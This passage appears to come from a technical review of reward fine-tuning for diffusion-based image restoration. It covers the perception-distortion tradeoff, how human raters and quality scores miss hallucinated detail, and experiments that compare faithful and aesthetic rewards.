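The tradeoff theorem allows a model to lose both accuracy and realism. If a mismatch counts as a distortion of 1 and a match as 0, the starting model has a distortion of 0.32 with perfect realism, which puts it on the curve. Tuning raised the distortion to 0.59 and made the outputs less realistic, so the reward moved the model away from the curve rather than along it.

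The result depends on which wall is more common. If 80% of the walls had been brick, the same reward would have raised the share of restorations showing brick to 97% and the probability of a match from 0.68 to 0.78. A reward for pleasing detail can make a model more accurate if the pleasing detail is usually correct.

### Realism and preference are different targets

As with the blue skies that raters might like, each brick wall could pass for a photograph, but brick appears too often.

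Tang (2024), in *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control*, bounds the distance between a tuned model's outputs and real data by the starting model's own distance plus a term that grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The bound is very loose. For the wall it is 1.71, although total variation can't exceed 1. The result therefore allows for drift away from real data but doesn't show that it happens.

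Evidence that this happens comes from text-to-image models. In *NORMGUARD*, Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tuned an image generator on PickScore, a reward trained on people's choices between pictures. Between training iterations 160 and 200, PickScore rose from 0.898 to 0.905, while the score from a detector of AI-generated images, which is higher for more photographic pictures, fell from 0.259 to 0.240. These are small changes in one run, and the detector judges single pictures, which is narrower than realism as the theorem defines it.

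Variety is closer to that sense, because a model that keeps producing similar images cannot match how often different images occur in reality. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, to put the right objects in the right places. Without a penalty on drift, the score for this task rose from 0.63 to 0.94, but variety among pictures for the same prompt fell from 21.8 to 15.9. The reward came from an automatic check of the objects, so variety can fall even when the reward isn't based on human taste.

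### How a faithful reward erases rare detail

Now suppose the reward is 1 when the restoration matches the original and 0 when it doesn't. This full-reference reward is easy to compute during training because the ground truth is available. But the model receives only the input, so it can learn only from the average reward, which is 0.8 for a smooth wall and 0.2 for a brick one.

With the same $\beta$, the weights become $0.8 \times e^{1.6} = 3.96$ for smooth and $0.2 \times e^{0.4} = 0.30$ for brick. The share of smooth outputs rises to 93%, and the probability of a match rises to 0.76.

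| Model | Brick shown | Match | False brick | Missed brick | Distance from real frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 20% | 68% | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| Reward for brick | 65% | 41% | 52% | 7% | 0.45 |
| Reward for a match | 7% | 76% | 6% | 19% | 0.13 |

The faithful reward cuts false brick by almost two thirds, but the model now shows real brick walls correctly only 7% of the time, down from 20%. This time the model does move along the tradeoff curve, giving up realism for accuracy. Despite its faults, the reward for brick produces the model that misses the fewest brick walls.

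Tuning reduces rarer details more sharply, and in a medical scan such a detail might be a tumour. *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration* (Cohen, Bahat and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model to fill in the eye region of a masked face. About 2 in 100 results had glasses, and none of the first ten did. If those frequencies were correct, tuning for a match with $\beta = 0.5$ would reduce glasses from 1 result in 50 to about 1 in 335. A user would probably never see them, even after asking for many versions.

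A weaker penalty makes this worse. Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, even if the reward is perfect. In the wall example, that model would always restore a smooth wall, which is right 80% of the time but wrong for every brick wall. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that when the penalty is weak, the target distribution itself is concentrated on few outputs, so better training would not bring the variety back.

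A reward designer can give rare detail more weight. If the reward for correctly showing brick were 5 instead of 1, the model would show brick 27% of the time, but the probability of a match would fall to 0.64. The designer has to decide how many cases of false brick are as bad as one case of missed brick, and using an average match score sets that ratio by default.

### What limits the effect

The most direct limit is $\beta$. With the reward for brick, the tuned model shows brick 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 65% at 0.5 and 93% at 0.25. He and colleagues saw a similar pattern when training Stable Diffusion to render written words. Training for 600 steps without a penalty raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.92 but lowered HPSv3, a human-preference score not used in the reward, from 9.70 to 8.32. With a small penalty, accuracy reached only 0.86, but HPSv3 rose slightly to 9.89.

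The penalty may, however, only slow training down. The comparison above matches models by number of training steps, not by reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared image generators that had reached similar rewards with and without a penalty, and found similar reward hacking in both.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found much the same in language models. They used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and tuned language models to score well on the smaller models. The gold score first rose and then fell as tuning continued. Penalizing the language model for drifting from its original version made the gold score level off sooner, but for a given amount of drift the score was no better than without the penalty. They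 warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

If the penalty mostly just slows the tuning, stopping early should have a similar effect. In Pan and colleagues' run, stopping at iteration 160 would have kept the higher realism score and lowered PickScore by less than 0.01. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the reward is still rising when the damage begins. Combining rewards delays the damage somewhat. When Liang and colleagues rewarded only correct objects, backgrounds went missing, and adding a human-preference reward brought them back. The model could still come to rely on shortcuts if trained long enough, so Liang and colleagues keep early stopping as a safeguard.

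Restoration has a further limit that text-to-image generation lacks, which is the degraded input. *ReGuidance* (2025) writes the posterior itself as a reward-weighted distribution, with agreement with the input as the reward. Adding a preference reward to that expression gives

$$\pi^*(x \mid y) \propto q(x)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y - Hx\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{r(y,x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $q$ is the distribution of natural images, $H$ the degradation and $\sigma$ the noise level. In the wall example, the preference for brick adds 2 to the exponent. A brick wall that misses the input by a distance of $2\sigma$ loses exactly 2, compared with a smooth wall that fits perfectly, and the preference has no net effect. With little noise, even a faint mismatch is enough. But if both walls shrink to the same small image, they fit equally well and nothing offsets the reward.

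The same holds if the input is only partly informative. If it leaves a 1% chance of brick, the reward still multiplies the odds by 7.4, but the chance rises only to 7%. Good inputs keep invented detail rare, though they don't prevent a large relative increase.

Li and colleagues limit how much preferences can change a picture. Their method adds noise to a first restoration and removes it again to produce candidates. They keep the noise scale between 0.1 and 0.3 because 0.4 visibly altered the picture's structure. They then tie the coarse content to the first restoration and apply the preferences to fine texture. This should protect a roofline, but the preferences can still change brickwork, which is fine texture. Any coarse error in the first restoration also stays, because the method ties the result to that restoration rather than the original.

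Finally, a real starting model is not the true posterior. Suppose it shows brick only 5% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. The reward for brick raises this to 28%, which is closer to the truth, although the probability of a match falls from 0.77 to 0.63. A reward for texture can therefore make an overly smooth model more realistic, at least until it overshoots. The starting model also limits what tuning can add, because if its probability of producing brick is zero, no reward in the formula can raise it.

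### Where real training departs from the formula

DPO infers reward gaps from how often one output beats another. If an automatic score ranks every brick wall above every smooth one, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite reward gap to fit the 100% win rate. The optimal model then produces only brick walls, whatever the value of $\beta$. Only early stopping or the limits of the network keep the model from reaching that optimum.

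GRPO can also exaggerate trivial differences in score, because it divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 69.9, 70, 70 and 70.1 therefore push the model exactly as hard as 60, 70, 70 and 80. He and colleagues found that dropping this division reduced reward hacking but did not end it. The exaggeration may matter more in restoration, where the outputs for one input are often nearly alike.

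Training can also change features that the reward does not favour. Pan and colleagues studied flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models and turn noise into a picture by following a computed velocity at each step. Three tuning methods, including DPO, made these velocities 5% to 15% larger. The pictures had harsh contrast, over-sharpened edges and odd white balance. But in 6,400 samples, scaling the velocities up or down had no consistent effect on the reward. The formula does not predict the larger velocities, because in it only reward gaps change the odds.

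One remedy, NormGuard, penalizes a velocity only when it exceeds the starting model's. In seven comparisons, two AI judges preferred the resulting pictures every time and the realism score improved in six, with almost no loss of reward. Other remedies include RealGen, which rewards pictures that a detector takes for photographs, RewardDance, which enlarges the reward model, and Pref-GRPO, which replaces single scores with comparisons between pairs. These were all developed for text-to-image generation, but *FinPercep-RM* (2025) describes a similar weakness in super-resolution. Quality scores that reduce a whole picture to one number are insensitive to small local defects, so artefacts can earn high rewards.

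Researchers could test the formula directly on a restoration model by drawing several hundred outputs for one input before and after tuning, counting how many show the detail in question, and comparing the change in odds with $\exp(\text{reward gap}/\beta)$. A change of a different size, or details that the starting model never produced, would count against the formula. The claim that a pleasing reward lowers accuracy needs a separate test against the ground truth. If outputs matched the ground truth more often after tuning with a no-reference reward, that would mean the details the reward favoured were usually present in the original image.

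## Whether quality scores and human raters notice invented detail

A preference reward can discourage invented detail only if that detail lowers the score. Several research groups have tested whether it does by asking people to look for false content in restored images and comparing their answers with the scores. The groups define hallucination differently, so their raters were not all looking for the same thing.

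### Rival definitions of hallucination

In *Hallucination Score*, Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025) always count content as a hallucination if it could not have been present in the low-resolution input. They count content that fits the input but differs from the original only to the extent that people can recognize it as anomalous. New texture that nobody would find out of place is acceptable, and so is blur. These rules suit their purpose, since several of them work at Samsung and they worry about digital zoom on phones, where a mangled face puts customers off more than a blurry one does.

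Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, use a much stricter definition, which covers any loss or alteration of what the original shows and any added content that the original does not support, whether or not it looks odd. This includes more than invented detail, since a digit that is blurred away also counts.

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) excludes ordinary blur and divides the remaining errors into visible artifacts and plausible falsehoods. Viewers can often spot visible artifacts in the output alone, but plausible falsehoods look reasonable until someone compares them with the original.

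If a restored security-camera picture gave a man a small scar that he doesn't have, Ryou and colleagues would count the scar as a hallucination, and Jin and colleagues would call it a plausible falsehood. Under Ren and colleagues' second rule it hardly counts, because a scar on a cheek is not anomalous. They do want changes of meaning to count, so a wrong digit on a number plate would probably qualify if someone checked it against the original, but the scar doesn't change the scene's meaning. They acknowledge that their method reduces implausible hallucinations but may leave plausible ones.

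If the police are looking for a man with a scar, a false scar in the restored picture is worse than a melted-looking eye, because they can see that the eye is wrong and know not to trust the picture. A definition of error that depends on what people notice leaves out the errors most likely to mislead them.

The strict definition also has a drawback, since almost every enlarged photograph gets some detail wrong, such as the texture of grass. Rocafort, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Preserving High-level Fidelity in Super-Resolution*, argue that variation is tolerable where an image carries little information, as in grass, knitwear or hair. They count only errors that people easily identify, such as changed text, faces and objects. That seems reasonable for comparing models on everyday photographs, but it would also miss the scar if viewers overlooked it.

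### The same pictures with and without the original

Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test of what raters miss. They blurred 1,000 photographs of faces, added noise, and restored each one twice, once with DPS, a standard diffusion method, and once with a modified version meant to add less unsupported content. Three readers compared the two restorations of each face and could call a tie. In one study they saw only the restorations, and in another they also saw the original.

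For motion blur, a majority of readers preferred the modified method on 2 faces and DPS on 4 when they couldn't see the original, compared with 23 and 5 when they could. For Gaussian blur, the counts went from 7 and 6 to 25 and 4. Both studies used the same restorations, so the difference in faithfulness was present in both, but readers could seldom see it without the original.

They also restored faces with a large square missing. The modified method won 68–6 on these even without the original, and 102–10 with it. This is probably because a model that has to make up the middle of a face often gets it visibly wrong.

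These numbers are small. Even with the original, more than 97% of the blurred faces ended in a tie. The advantage also mostly disappeared on a wider range of photographs. For Gaussian blur with the original, the count there was only 8 to 3, which could easily be chance. The experiment shows that raters can miss plausible false detail, but it doesn't measure how common such detail is.

It also shows faithfulness and realism moving in opposite directions on motion blur, where the modified method had a slightly higher PSNR but a worse FID (39.1 against 35.9).

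Raters who see only the restored image can report artefacts, impossible anatomy and unpleasant texture, and can say which picture they prefer. They cannot identify plausible false details, because nothing in the image shows that they are false. Raters who also see the original can catch these details, but only if they notice them and recognize that they matter. An untrained rater may dismiss a changed spot on a scan that a radiologist might consider important. Because this comparison requires an original, researchers mostly use images they have degraded themselves.

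The data behind most preference rewards, such as the ratings that trained MUSIQ, resemble the output-only design, though the data behind LPIPS do not.

### How existing scores compare with human judgments

In *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors*, Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues (2025) compared no-reference quality scores with human judgments, including a collection in which people chose the better-looking of two enlargements of the same small image. MUSIQ, one of these scores, predicted people's taste well, rating their favourite higher in 82.7% of the test pairs where they had a clear one.

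In the other collection, people compared each photograph with a set of enhanced versions and rated each version as better, similar or worse. Only 1,270 of the 20,193 sets contained a version rated worse. On those sets, MUSIQ's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.17 with the human ranking, where 1 means that the two orders agree completely, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one reverses the other. In 95% of these sets, MUSIQ placed at least one version rated worse above one rated similar.

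Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bad versions may not have been low in quality, or may have had faults that nobody could recognize without a reference image. A version can be worse without showing anything false, so this is only indirect evidence about invented detail.

Two other studies asked raters directly about false content and showed them the original images. Rocafort and colleagues collected 723 outputs from five super-resolution models. At least 12 people saw each output beside its original and answered yes or no to whether its high-level meaning had changed. Ryou and colleagues shrank 90 photographs to a quarter of their width and height, then restored each with six generative models. The resulting test set, VHA-bench, contains 540 outputs. Their 200 participants rated hallucination from 1 to 5 and were told to ignore differences in sharpness or noise. Each output received about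 20 ratings.

| Score | Uses the original | Correlation in Rocafort and colleagues | Correlation in Ryou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSIQ | no | not tested | −0.008 |
| CLIP-IQA | no | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| PSNR | yes | 0.451 | 0.162 |
| SSIM | yes | 0.536 | 0.010 |
| LPIPS | yes | 0.768 | 0.083 |

In both studies, the no-reference scores have almost no relation to people's judgments of false content. On VHA-bench, for example, an output's MUSIQ score is almost useless for predicting how much of the picture people judged false. A reward built on such a score would not always push a model toward false detail, but it would do very little to discourage it.

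The full-reference scores are harder to interpret because LPIPS does well in one study and fails in the other. The choice of images probably explains much of this. Rocafort and colleagues picked outputs ranging from nearly identical to the original to completely different, including one in which a man on a quad bike had turned into a parakeet. Almost any comparison with the original will detect a change that large. VHA-bench contains only outputs of generative models working from the same mild degradation, so the differences are likely to be subtler. If so, catching false detail requires comparison with the original, but the usual comparison methods catch mainly the large errors.

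In Rocafort and colleagues' study, models that produced attractive images did not always preserve the original content. SeeSR, a diffusion model that earlier evaluations had rated highly for quality, often changed what was in the picture. The researchers attribute this to the part of SeeSR that describes the small input image in words. If that part labels a blurred bride as a rock, SeeSR draws a convincing rock. StableSR, an older model with less attractive outputs, kept most of the original content.

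### Scores built to detect hallucination

Ren and colleagues instead used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, to score hallucinations. They gave it the small input, the restoration and the original, and defined hallucinations as imaginary content absent from the original. They instructed it not to penalize blur or missing detail, and to concentrate on additions that change the meaning of the scene or are jarring, such as wrong facial features or distorted text. The model returns a score with a written reason. A 1 means several severe hallucinations, a 3 means minor added texture that is noticeable but not very disturbing, and a 5 means none.

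To check GPT-4o's scores, 11 people rated 276 outputs on the same scale while viewing the input and the original. The outputs came from 92 image crops, each restored by three diffusion models. GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the average human rating and differed from that average about as much as a typical single rater's did. Its scores are therefore useful for comparing models over thousands of images, but less reliable for any one image.

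They then had GPT-4o score 12,000 outputs from four models for hallucinations. These scores correlated only weakly with squared error (0.25) and LPIPS (0.17). The correlation with MUSIQ was −0.23, so pictures with higher quality scores tended to have more hallucinations. This correlation was also negative within each of the four models, so it doesn't only reflect differences between models, such as a blurry model inventing little detail and also scoring badly on quality.

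Ryou and colleagues' method, VHA, replaces the single rating with many small questions. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, lists things it can see in the original, from objects and text to colours, edges and textures. For each it writes a question $q$ and a short answer $a$. It then does the same for the restoration. The support that an image $I$ gives to an answer is

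$$s(I; q, a) = \ell(I; q, a) - \ell(\varnothing; q, a)$$

where $\ell(I; q, a)$ is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the words of the answer when it has the image, and $\varnothing$ means that it has no image. Subtracting the second term removes answers that the model could have guessed from the question.

With $x$ for the original and $\hat x$ for the restoration, VHA averages the loss of support in each direction:

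$$F = \frac{1}{|Q_x|} \sum_{Q_x} \big[s(x) - s(\hat x)\big], \qquad R = \frac{1}{|Q_{\hat x}|} \sum_{Q_{\hat x}} \max\big(s(\hat x) - s(x) - 0.5,\ 0\big)$$

$Q_x$ is the set of questions written from the original, so $F$ rises when the restoration loses or changes content. $Q_{\hat x}$ is the set written from the restoration, so $R$ rises when the restoration contains something the original does not support. An answer contributes nothing if the image it came from supports it too weakly. The final score is $F + R$, and lower is better.

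Made-up support values for the number plate whose middle digit changed from 1 to 0 show how the score can miss an error. Suppose the original supports the answer "1" with 3 and the restoration supports it with −1, which adds 4 to the first sum. The restoration supports "0" with 3 and the original supports it with −1, which adds 4 to the second. The method writes up to 18 questions per image. If it writes all 18, and both images support the other 17 answers in each set equally well, the total is $4/18 + 4/18 = 0.44$. The lowest average that Ryou and colleagues report for any model on a standard set of real photographs is 0.95. A picture with one false digit could therefore score better than even the best model's average, because the score averages the wrong answer with the correct ones.

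On VHA-bench, VHA's correlation with the human ratings was 0.618, far higher than that of any existing quality or similarity score. Giving the same vision-language model Ren and colleagues' prompt reached 0.543, and simply asking it for a rating reached 0.497. Most of the improvement over the older scores therefore comes from having a capable model compare the two images, and the questions add somewhat less.

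Using only questions about objects, text and scenes gave a correlation of 0.539, compared with 0.204 for questions about colour, edges and texture. People may care less about false texture, even when the original is beside it, or the model may be poor at describing texture. Either would be a problem for Li and colleagues' test-time method, which confines preferences to fine texture, where these checks are least likely to catch invented detail.

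### How often experts find hallucinations

In *LL-Bench*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) counted hallucinations on a much larger scale. They collected 28,919 restorations of 2,469 degraded photographs, covering 16 tasks such as deblurring and rain removal. The restorations came from 21 conventional restoration models and 10 large generative models, which are general-purpose systems for creating and editing pictures. The judges were 52 people with a background in photography or computer vision. They saw each degraded photograph beside all its restorations, ranked the restorations by overall quality, and marked each one as hallucinated or not. They agreed fairly well on the hallucination labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

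The conventional models hallucinated in about 4% of their outputs (4.09% for single-task models and 3.98% for multi-task models). Among the large generative models, NanoBanana had the lowest rate, at 7.9%. BAGEL, an open model, had the highest and hallucinated in roughly half of its outputs, 12.8 times the conventional average.

The experts did not see an original, and for 904 of the photographs there was none. They could mark a restoration that clashed with the degraded photograph or looked wrong in itself, but they would have missed a plausible invented detail that fitted the blur. The common faults also included colour shifts and cropped or displaced pictures, which are not invented detail. The true rate of invented detail could therefore be higher or lower than the 4%. GPT-4o, which did see the originals, gave 38% of SeeSR's outputs one of the two worst scores, but the images and the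 judge were different, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Most of the large generative models matched or beat the conventional ones on overall quality, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 did best across the tasks. Yet every large model hallucinated at least about twice as often as the conventional average. The models the judges liked best were not the most faithful, even though the judges were experts who could see the input, and Liu and colleagues had asked them to consider fidelity. The comparison is between models, so it doesn't show that the experts preferred the hallucinated version of any particular picture.

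Scores trained on people's preferences between generated images did not reliably match the experts' rankings either. HPSv3, one such score, had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those rankings for removing compression artefacts, but −0.45 for removing rain. Perhaps this is because a rainy street can make an attractive photograph, and a score computed without the input cannot account for whether the rain was meant to be removed.

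Liu and colleagues trained their own evaluator, LL-Score, on these labels and propose using it as a reward. It takes the degraded input as well as the restoration, which should help with errors like the rain. But the people who labeled hallucinations had no original to compare against, so the training data has no labeled examples of false details they couldn't detect without one.

### Tuning models against these scores

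If a score detects false detail, training on it should reduce false detail. Rocafort and colleagues trained a network to predict their raters' answers from an output and its original, then added its predictions to SeeSR's training loss. The predicted rate of changed content, measured with a second network not used in the training, fell from 0.434 to 0.412, and PSNR rose from 20.7 to 21.1 dB. After the training, SeeSR correctly restored the bride it had previously turned into a rock, but an invented sink remained in another picture. The improvement was small, but it came with no loss on the quality measures they report.

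Ren and colleagues could not train directly on GPT-4o's scores, which are expensive and don't show how to change each pixel. Instead, they rewarded similarity between DINO's internal responses to the restoration and to the original. DINO is a vision network sensitive to what a picture contains. They added a term based on MUSIQ to keep the pictures sharp, and varied its weight.

| Training of SeeSR | PSNR (dB) | MUSIQ | GPT-4o score (5 = no hallucination) |
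|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.68 | 68.67 | 2.99 |
| DINO only | 23.51 | 62.45 | 3.91 |
| DINO + 0.05 × MUSIQ | 23.02 | 70.33 | 3.85 |
| DINO + 0.1 × MUSIQ | 22.81 | 73.36 | 3.61 |
| Squared error only | 25.94 | 44.0 | 3.65 |
| Squared error + 0.005 × MUSIQ | 25.63 | 75.0 | 1.61 |

With the DINO reward and a moderate MUSIQ term, hallucination fell considerably, quality rose slightly, and PSNR fell by 0.66 dB. Doubling the MUSIQ weight raised the quality score but brought back some of the hallucination. The starting model and test images were the same throughout, so the change in reward is the likely cause.

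The most worrying result is the version of SeeSR in the last row. It gained almost 2 dB of PSNR over the untuned model and had the highest MUSIQ score in the table, so anyone checking only those two metrics would have called the training a success. But GPT-4o gave it by far the worst score for hallucination, and its LPIPS worsened from 0.319 to 0.435. The prompt given to GPT-4o emphasizes jarring errors, so the faults may be visible artefacts rather than plausible invented detail. Zhang and colleagues found that naive training on MUSIQ fills pictures with a structured noise that raises the score, and that restricting the training to a small set of added weights removes the noise.

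Even with that restriction, their tuned models could score higher than real photographs. One averaged 70.8 on MUSIQ, while the best version of each test photograph, original or enhanced, averaged 69.6. At that point, a higher score can no longer mean the picture is closer to any of those versions.

VHA takes 101 seconds per pair of images, so Ryou and colleagues trained a small network, VHA+, to predict its score in 17 milliseconds. VHA+ agreed with the human ratings slightly better than VHA did, with a correlation of 0.659. They then tuned VOSR, a recent super-resolution model, to lower its VHA+ score and raise its MUSIQ score. Every measure they report improved on both sets of test photographs. On the first set, PSNR rose from 23.8 to 24.3 dB and MUSIQ from 70.0 to 71.0, so tuning with a reward can improve quality and faithfulness together.

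The size of the gain depends on the score used. VHA+, which the training targeted, fell by 31% on that set, from 0.928 to 0.641, while VHA, which VHA+ is supposed to predict, fell by only 7%, from 1.019 to 0.949. On the second set, VHA+ fell by 34% and VHA by 5%. Gao and colleagues saw a similar gap in language models between a reward model and the larger model it imitated. VOSR may have learned partly to lower the small network's score without improving its images by as much. Ratings from people who can see the originals would show how much of the improvement is real.

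## Experiments that compare a faithful reward with a pleasing one

*FoA-SR* (Amjad Algarni and Peizhong Ju, June 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of the preference reward. It tunes one super-resolution model twice, once toward the original images and once toward high no-reference scores. Other groups have made similar comparisons, usually as side experiments in papers about new methods.

### One pool of outputs, two rewards

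Algarni and Ju trained FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight image generator with 32 billion parameters, for super-resolution on pairs of degraded and sharp photographs. They then restored the degraded image from each of 500 of these pairs four times, changing only the random seed, and used both rewards to rank the same 2,000 outputs.

Before combining the scores, they rescaled each one within its group of four, so that the best output gets 1 and the worst gets 0. PSNRs of 22, 23, 23.5 and 24 dB become 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With a bar for a rescaled score, the faithful reward is

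$$R_F = 0.30\,\bar s_{\text{PSNR}} + 0.30\,\bar s_{\text{SSIM}} + 0.20\,\bar s_{\text{LPIPS}} + 0.20\,\bar s_{\text{DISTS}}$$

and the aesthetic reward is

$$R_A = 0.25\,\bar s_{\text{CLIP-IQA}} + 0.25\,\bar s_{\text{MUSIQ}} + 0.25\,\bar s_{\text{MANIQA}} + 0.25\,\bar s_{\text{NIQE}}$$

DISTS is a full-reference score that compares structure and texture. MANIQA is a neural network that predicts quality from the output alone, and NIQE measures how far an image's statistics depart from those of natural photographs. When a lower score is better, as with LPIPS and NIQE, they reversed the score first.

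For each reward, they paired the highest-scoring output for each input with the lowest-scoring one, dropped pairs whose scores were close, and tuned a copy of the model for 500 steps with a version of the DPO loss.

The two rewards had different winners for 78.4% of the inputs. Algarni and Ju take this as direct evidence that faithful and aesthetic restoration are different criteria. They are, but the figure is close to chance, since two unrelated rankings of four outputs would have different winners 75% of the time. The average rank correlation between the rewards was −0.03, so the pleasing outputs in this pool were hardly less faithful than the rest. On the faithful reward, the aesthetic winner scored about as well as a random pick would have. It was 0.33 below the faithful winner, about half the gap between the best and worst outputs (0.65).

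After tuning, the two models were much further apart. These are the results on RealSR, a collection of photographs taken at different focal lengths, so that each blurry image has a real sharp counterpart:

| Model | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 22.72 | 0.279 | 69.5 | 110.0 |
| Faithful reward | 24.86 | 0.250 | 66.6 | 107.1 |
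| Aesthetic reward | 20.91 | 0.404 | 73.1 | 123.8 |
| Average of both rewards | 22.64 | 0.325 | 72.7 | 121.1 |

The 2.1 dB gain from the faithful reward is partly circular, because that reward includes PSNR. The gain also recovers accuracy lost by training the starting model with an LPIPS loss. A version trained without that loss had already reached 24.11 dB.

The loss of fidelity with the aesthetic reward is more informative. PSNR fell by 1.8 dB and LPIPS worsened by almost half. TOPIQ-FR and AFINE-FR, two other full-reference scores that neither reward included, also worsened.

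As with the reward for brick, the aesthetic model lost accuracy and, by two measures, realism. Its FID rose, meaning that its outputs as a group were statistically less like real photographs. NIQE also got slightly worse (from 4.94 to 5.05), although it made up a quarter of the reward. The other three scores in the reward, all from neural networks, went up.

On a second test set, 100 photographs from the DIV2K collection that Algarni and Ju degraded artificially, the differences were smaller. PSNR rose from 18.69 dB to 19.63 with the faithful reward and fell to 17.59 with the aesthetic one. LPIPS worsened slightly with both, from 0.402 to 0.406 with the faithful reward and 0.422 with the aesthetic one. The faithful model's MUSIQ score fell by more than three points, so some of its gain in PSNR may have come from smoothing.

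According to the formula behind DPO, favouring the pleasing outputs should reduce accuracy only slightly if those in the pool were about as faithful as the others. Yet the aesthetic model lost a lot of accuracy. Perhaps tuning exaggerated whatever distinguished winners from losers until the outputs no longer resembled anything in the pool. This is a guess, because the pool came from training images and the drop in accuracy was measured on test photographs. Scoring the aesthetic model's outputs on the original 500 inputs would test this explanation.

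### Checking the loss against the 3 dB ceiling

Blau and Michaeli proved that full realism needs at most twice the lowest possible squared error, so a model should not have to lose more than about 3 dB of accuracy to gain realism. On RealSR, the aesthetic model is 3.95 dB below the faithful one, which means about 2.5 times the error.

The true gap is probably larger, since the faithful model is not the most accurate possible. In the same comparison, an older model called OSEDiff scored 25.15 dB, 4.2 dB above the aesthetic model. Freirich and colleagues expect that realism usually requires a loss of less than 3 dB. So realism doesn't account for the whole loss, and the aesthetic reward probably caused part of it.

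On the DIV2K photographs the gap is only 2.04 dB, or 1.6 times the error, so the reward passes the check there. Passing doesn't show that the reward is sound, because a model can lose 2 dB without gaining any realism.

The check has two weaknesses. The first is that the ceiling applies to mean squared error, while the papers report PSNR averaged over photographs. For example, if a model's mean squared error rises from 10 to 100 on one photograph and stays at 1,000 on another, its average PSNR falls by 5 dB, but its error averaged over both photographs rises by only 9%. This mismatch may not matter much in practice. If the posterior is Gaussian, a posterior sample loses exactly 3 dB in average PSNR as well, though posteriors for real photographs are not Gaussian.

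The second weakness is more serious. The ceiling describes the best fully realistic estimate any model could produce, and a network tuned for 500 steps on 500 images may be far from it, so some of the excess could come from the network's faults.

A comparison with the starting model avoids both problems. Before tuning, the same network did better than the aesthetic model on all four full-reference scores in the faithful reward, and also on FID. The tradeoff therefore did not force the aesthetic model to be worse on both accuracy and measured realism, since the same architecture and supervised training had already achieved better results on both. FID is noisy on small test sets, which weakens this argument, but a rise from 110 to 124 is fairly large compared with the improvement of 3 from the faithful reward.

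### The same contrast in two other models

A year earlier, *DSPO* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran much the same test on a model that restores an image in a single step. Its fidelity reward used PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS, and its perception reward used NIQE, MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA, the same eight scores as in *FoA-SR*. A third version added all eight together.

Their method differs by splitting each restored image into regions, such as a face or a roof, and choosing winners and losers region by region, because the image that people prefer overall can contain false detail in one spot. In their example, the preferred picture is sharper almost everywhere but has hallucinated detail in a patch that is correct in the rejected picture. Ordinary DPO would reward the false patch along with everything else in the winning image.

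Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *RealSR-R1*, used GRPO on a model that works more like a chatbot. It first names the kinds of damage in the input, then alternates between describing the picture in words and drawing it at increasing resolution. The reward has four parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{degradation}} + R_{\text{understanding}} + R_{\text{generation}}$$

The format part is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The degradation part is the share of the damage that the model identifies correctly. The understanding part gives credit for each main object that an object detector finds in the degraded input and the model mentions in its first description. For the generation part, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL compares several restorations with the input and rates their quality, realism and consistency from 0 to 1.

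The understanding part addresses a source of invented detail. An earlier model of this type described a blurred view of rooftops as a church with a steeple and a cross, and then drew a church. But the detector also works only from the degraded input. Its accuracy on such images was a little over 80%, so the reward will sometimes train the model to misread an image.

To see how much the generation part mattered, Qiao and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge first with a combination of full-reference scores and then with a combination of no-reference scores. The other three parts stayed the same. This table gives the PSNR, in decibels, from all three studies:

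| Study and test photographs | Before tuning | Faithful reward | Pleasing reward | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FoA-SR*, RealSR | 22.72 | 24.86 | 20.91 | 3.95 |
| *FoA-SR*, DIV2K | 18.69 | 19.63 | 17.59 | 2.04 |
| Cai and colleagues, RealSR | 25.15 | 25.33 | 22.55 | 2.78 |
| Cai and colleagues, DRealSR | 27.92 | 28.57 | 25.36 | 3.21 |
| Qiao and colleagues, OST-Val | not reported | 19.89 | 17.73 | 2.16 |

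The pleasing reward gave lower PSNR and worse LPIPS than the faithful one in all five comparisons. Where PSNR from before tuning is available, tuning on the pleasing reward lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6 dB. The PSNR gap between the two rewards exceeds 3 dB in only two comparisons, and only slightly in one of them. The studies by Cai and Qiao share several authors, so they are not fully independent, but their models and training methods are quite different.

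The gain in appearance was sometimes small relative to the loss in fidelity. On RealSR, Cai and colleagues' perception reward raised MUSIQ by 1.1 points and lowered PSNR by 2.6 dB. Their candidates came from different model settings rather than different seeds, so the reward may have repeatedly favoured whichever setting added the most detail.

Qiao and colleagues also report results for a version with no generation reward, which had an LPIPS of 0.443. LPIPS improved to 0.367 with full-reference scores as the generation reward and to 0.412 with the Qwen judge, but worsened to 0.478 with no-reference scores. The four versions rank in the same order on SSIM. By both measures, the model's outputs were further from the originals with the no-reference reward than with no generation reward.

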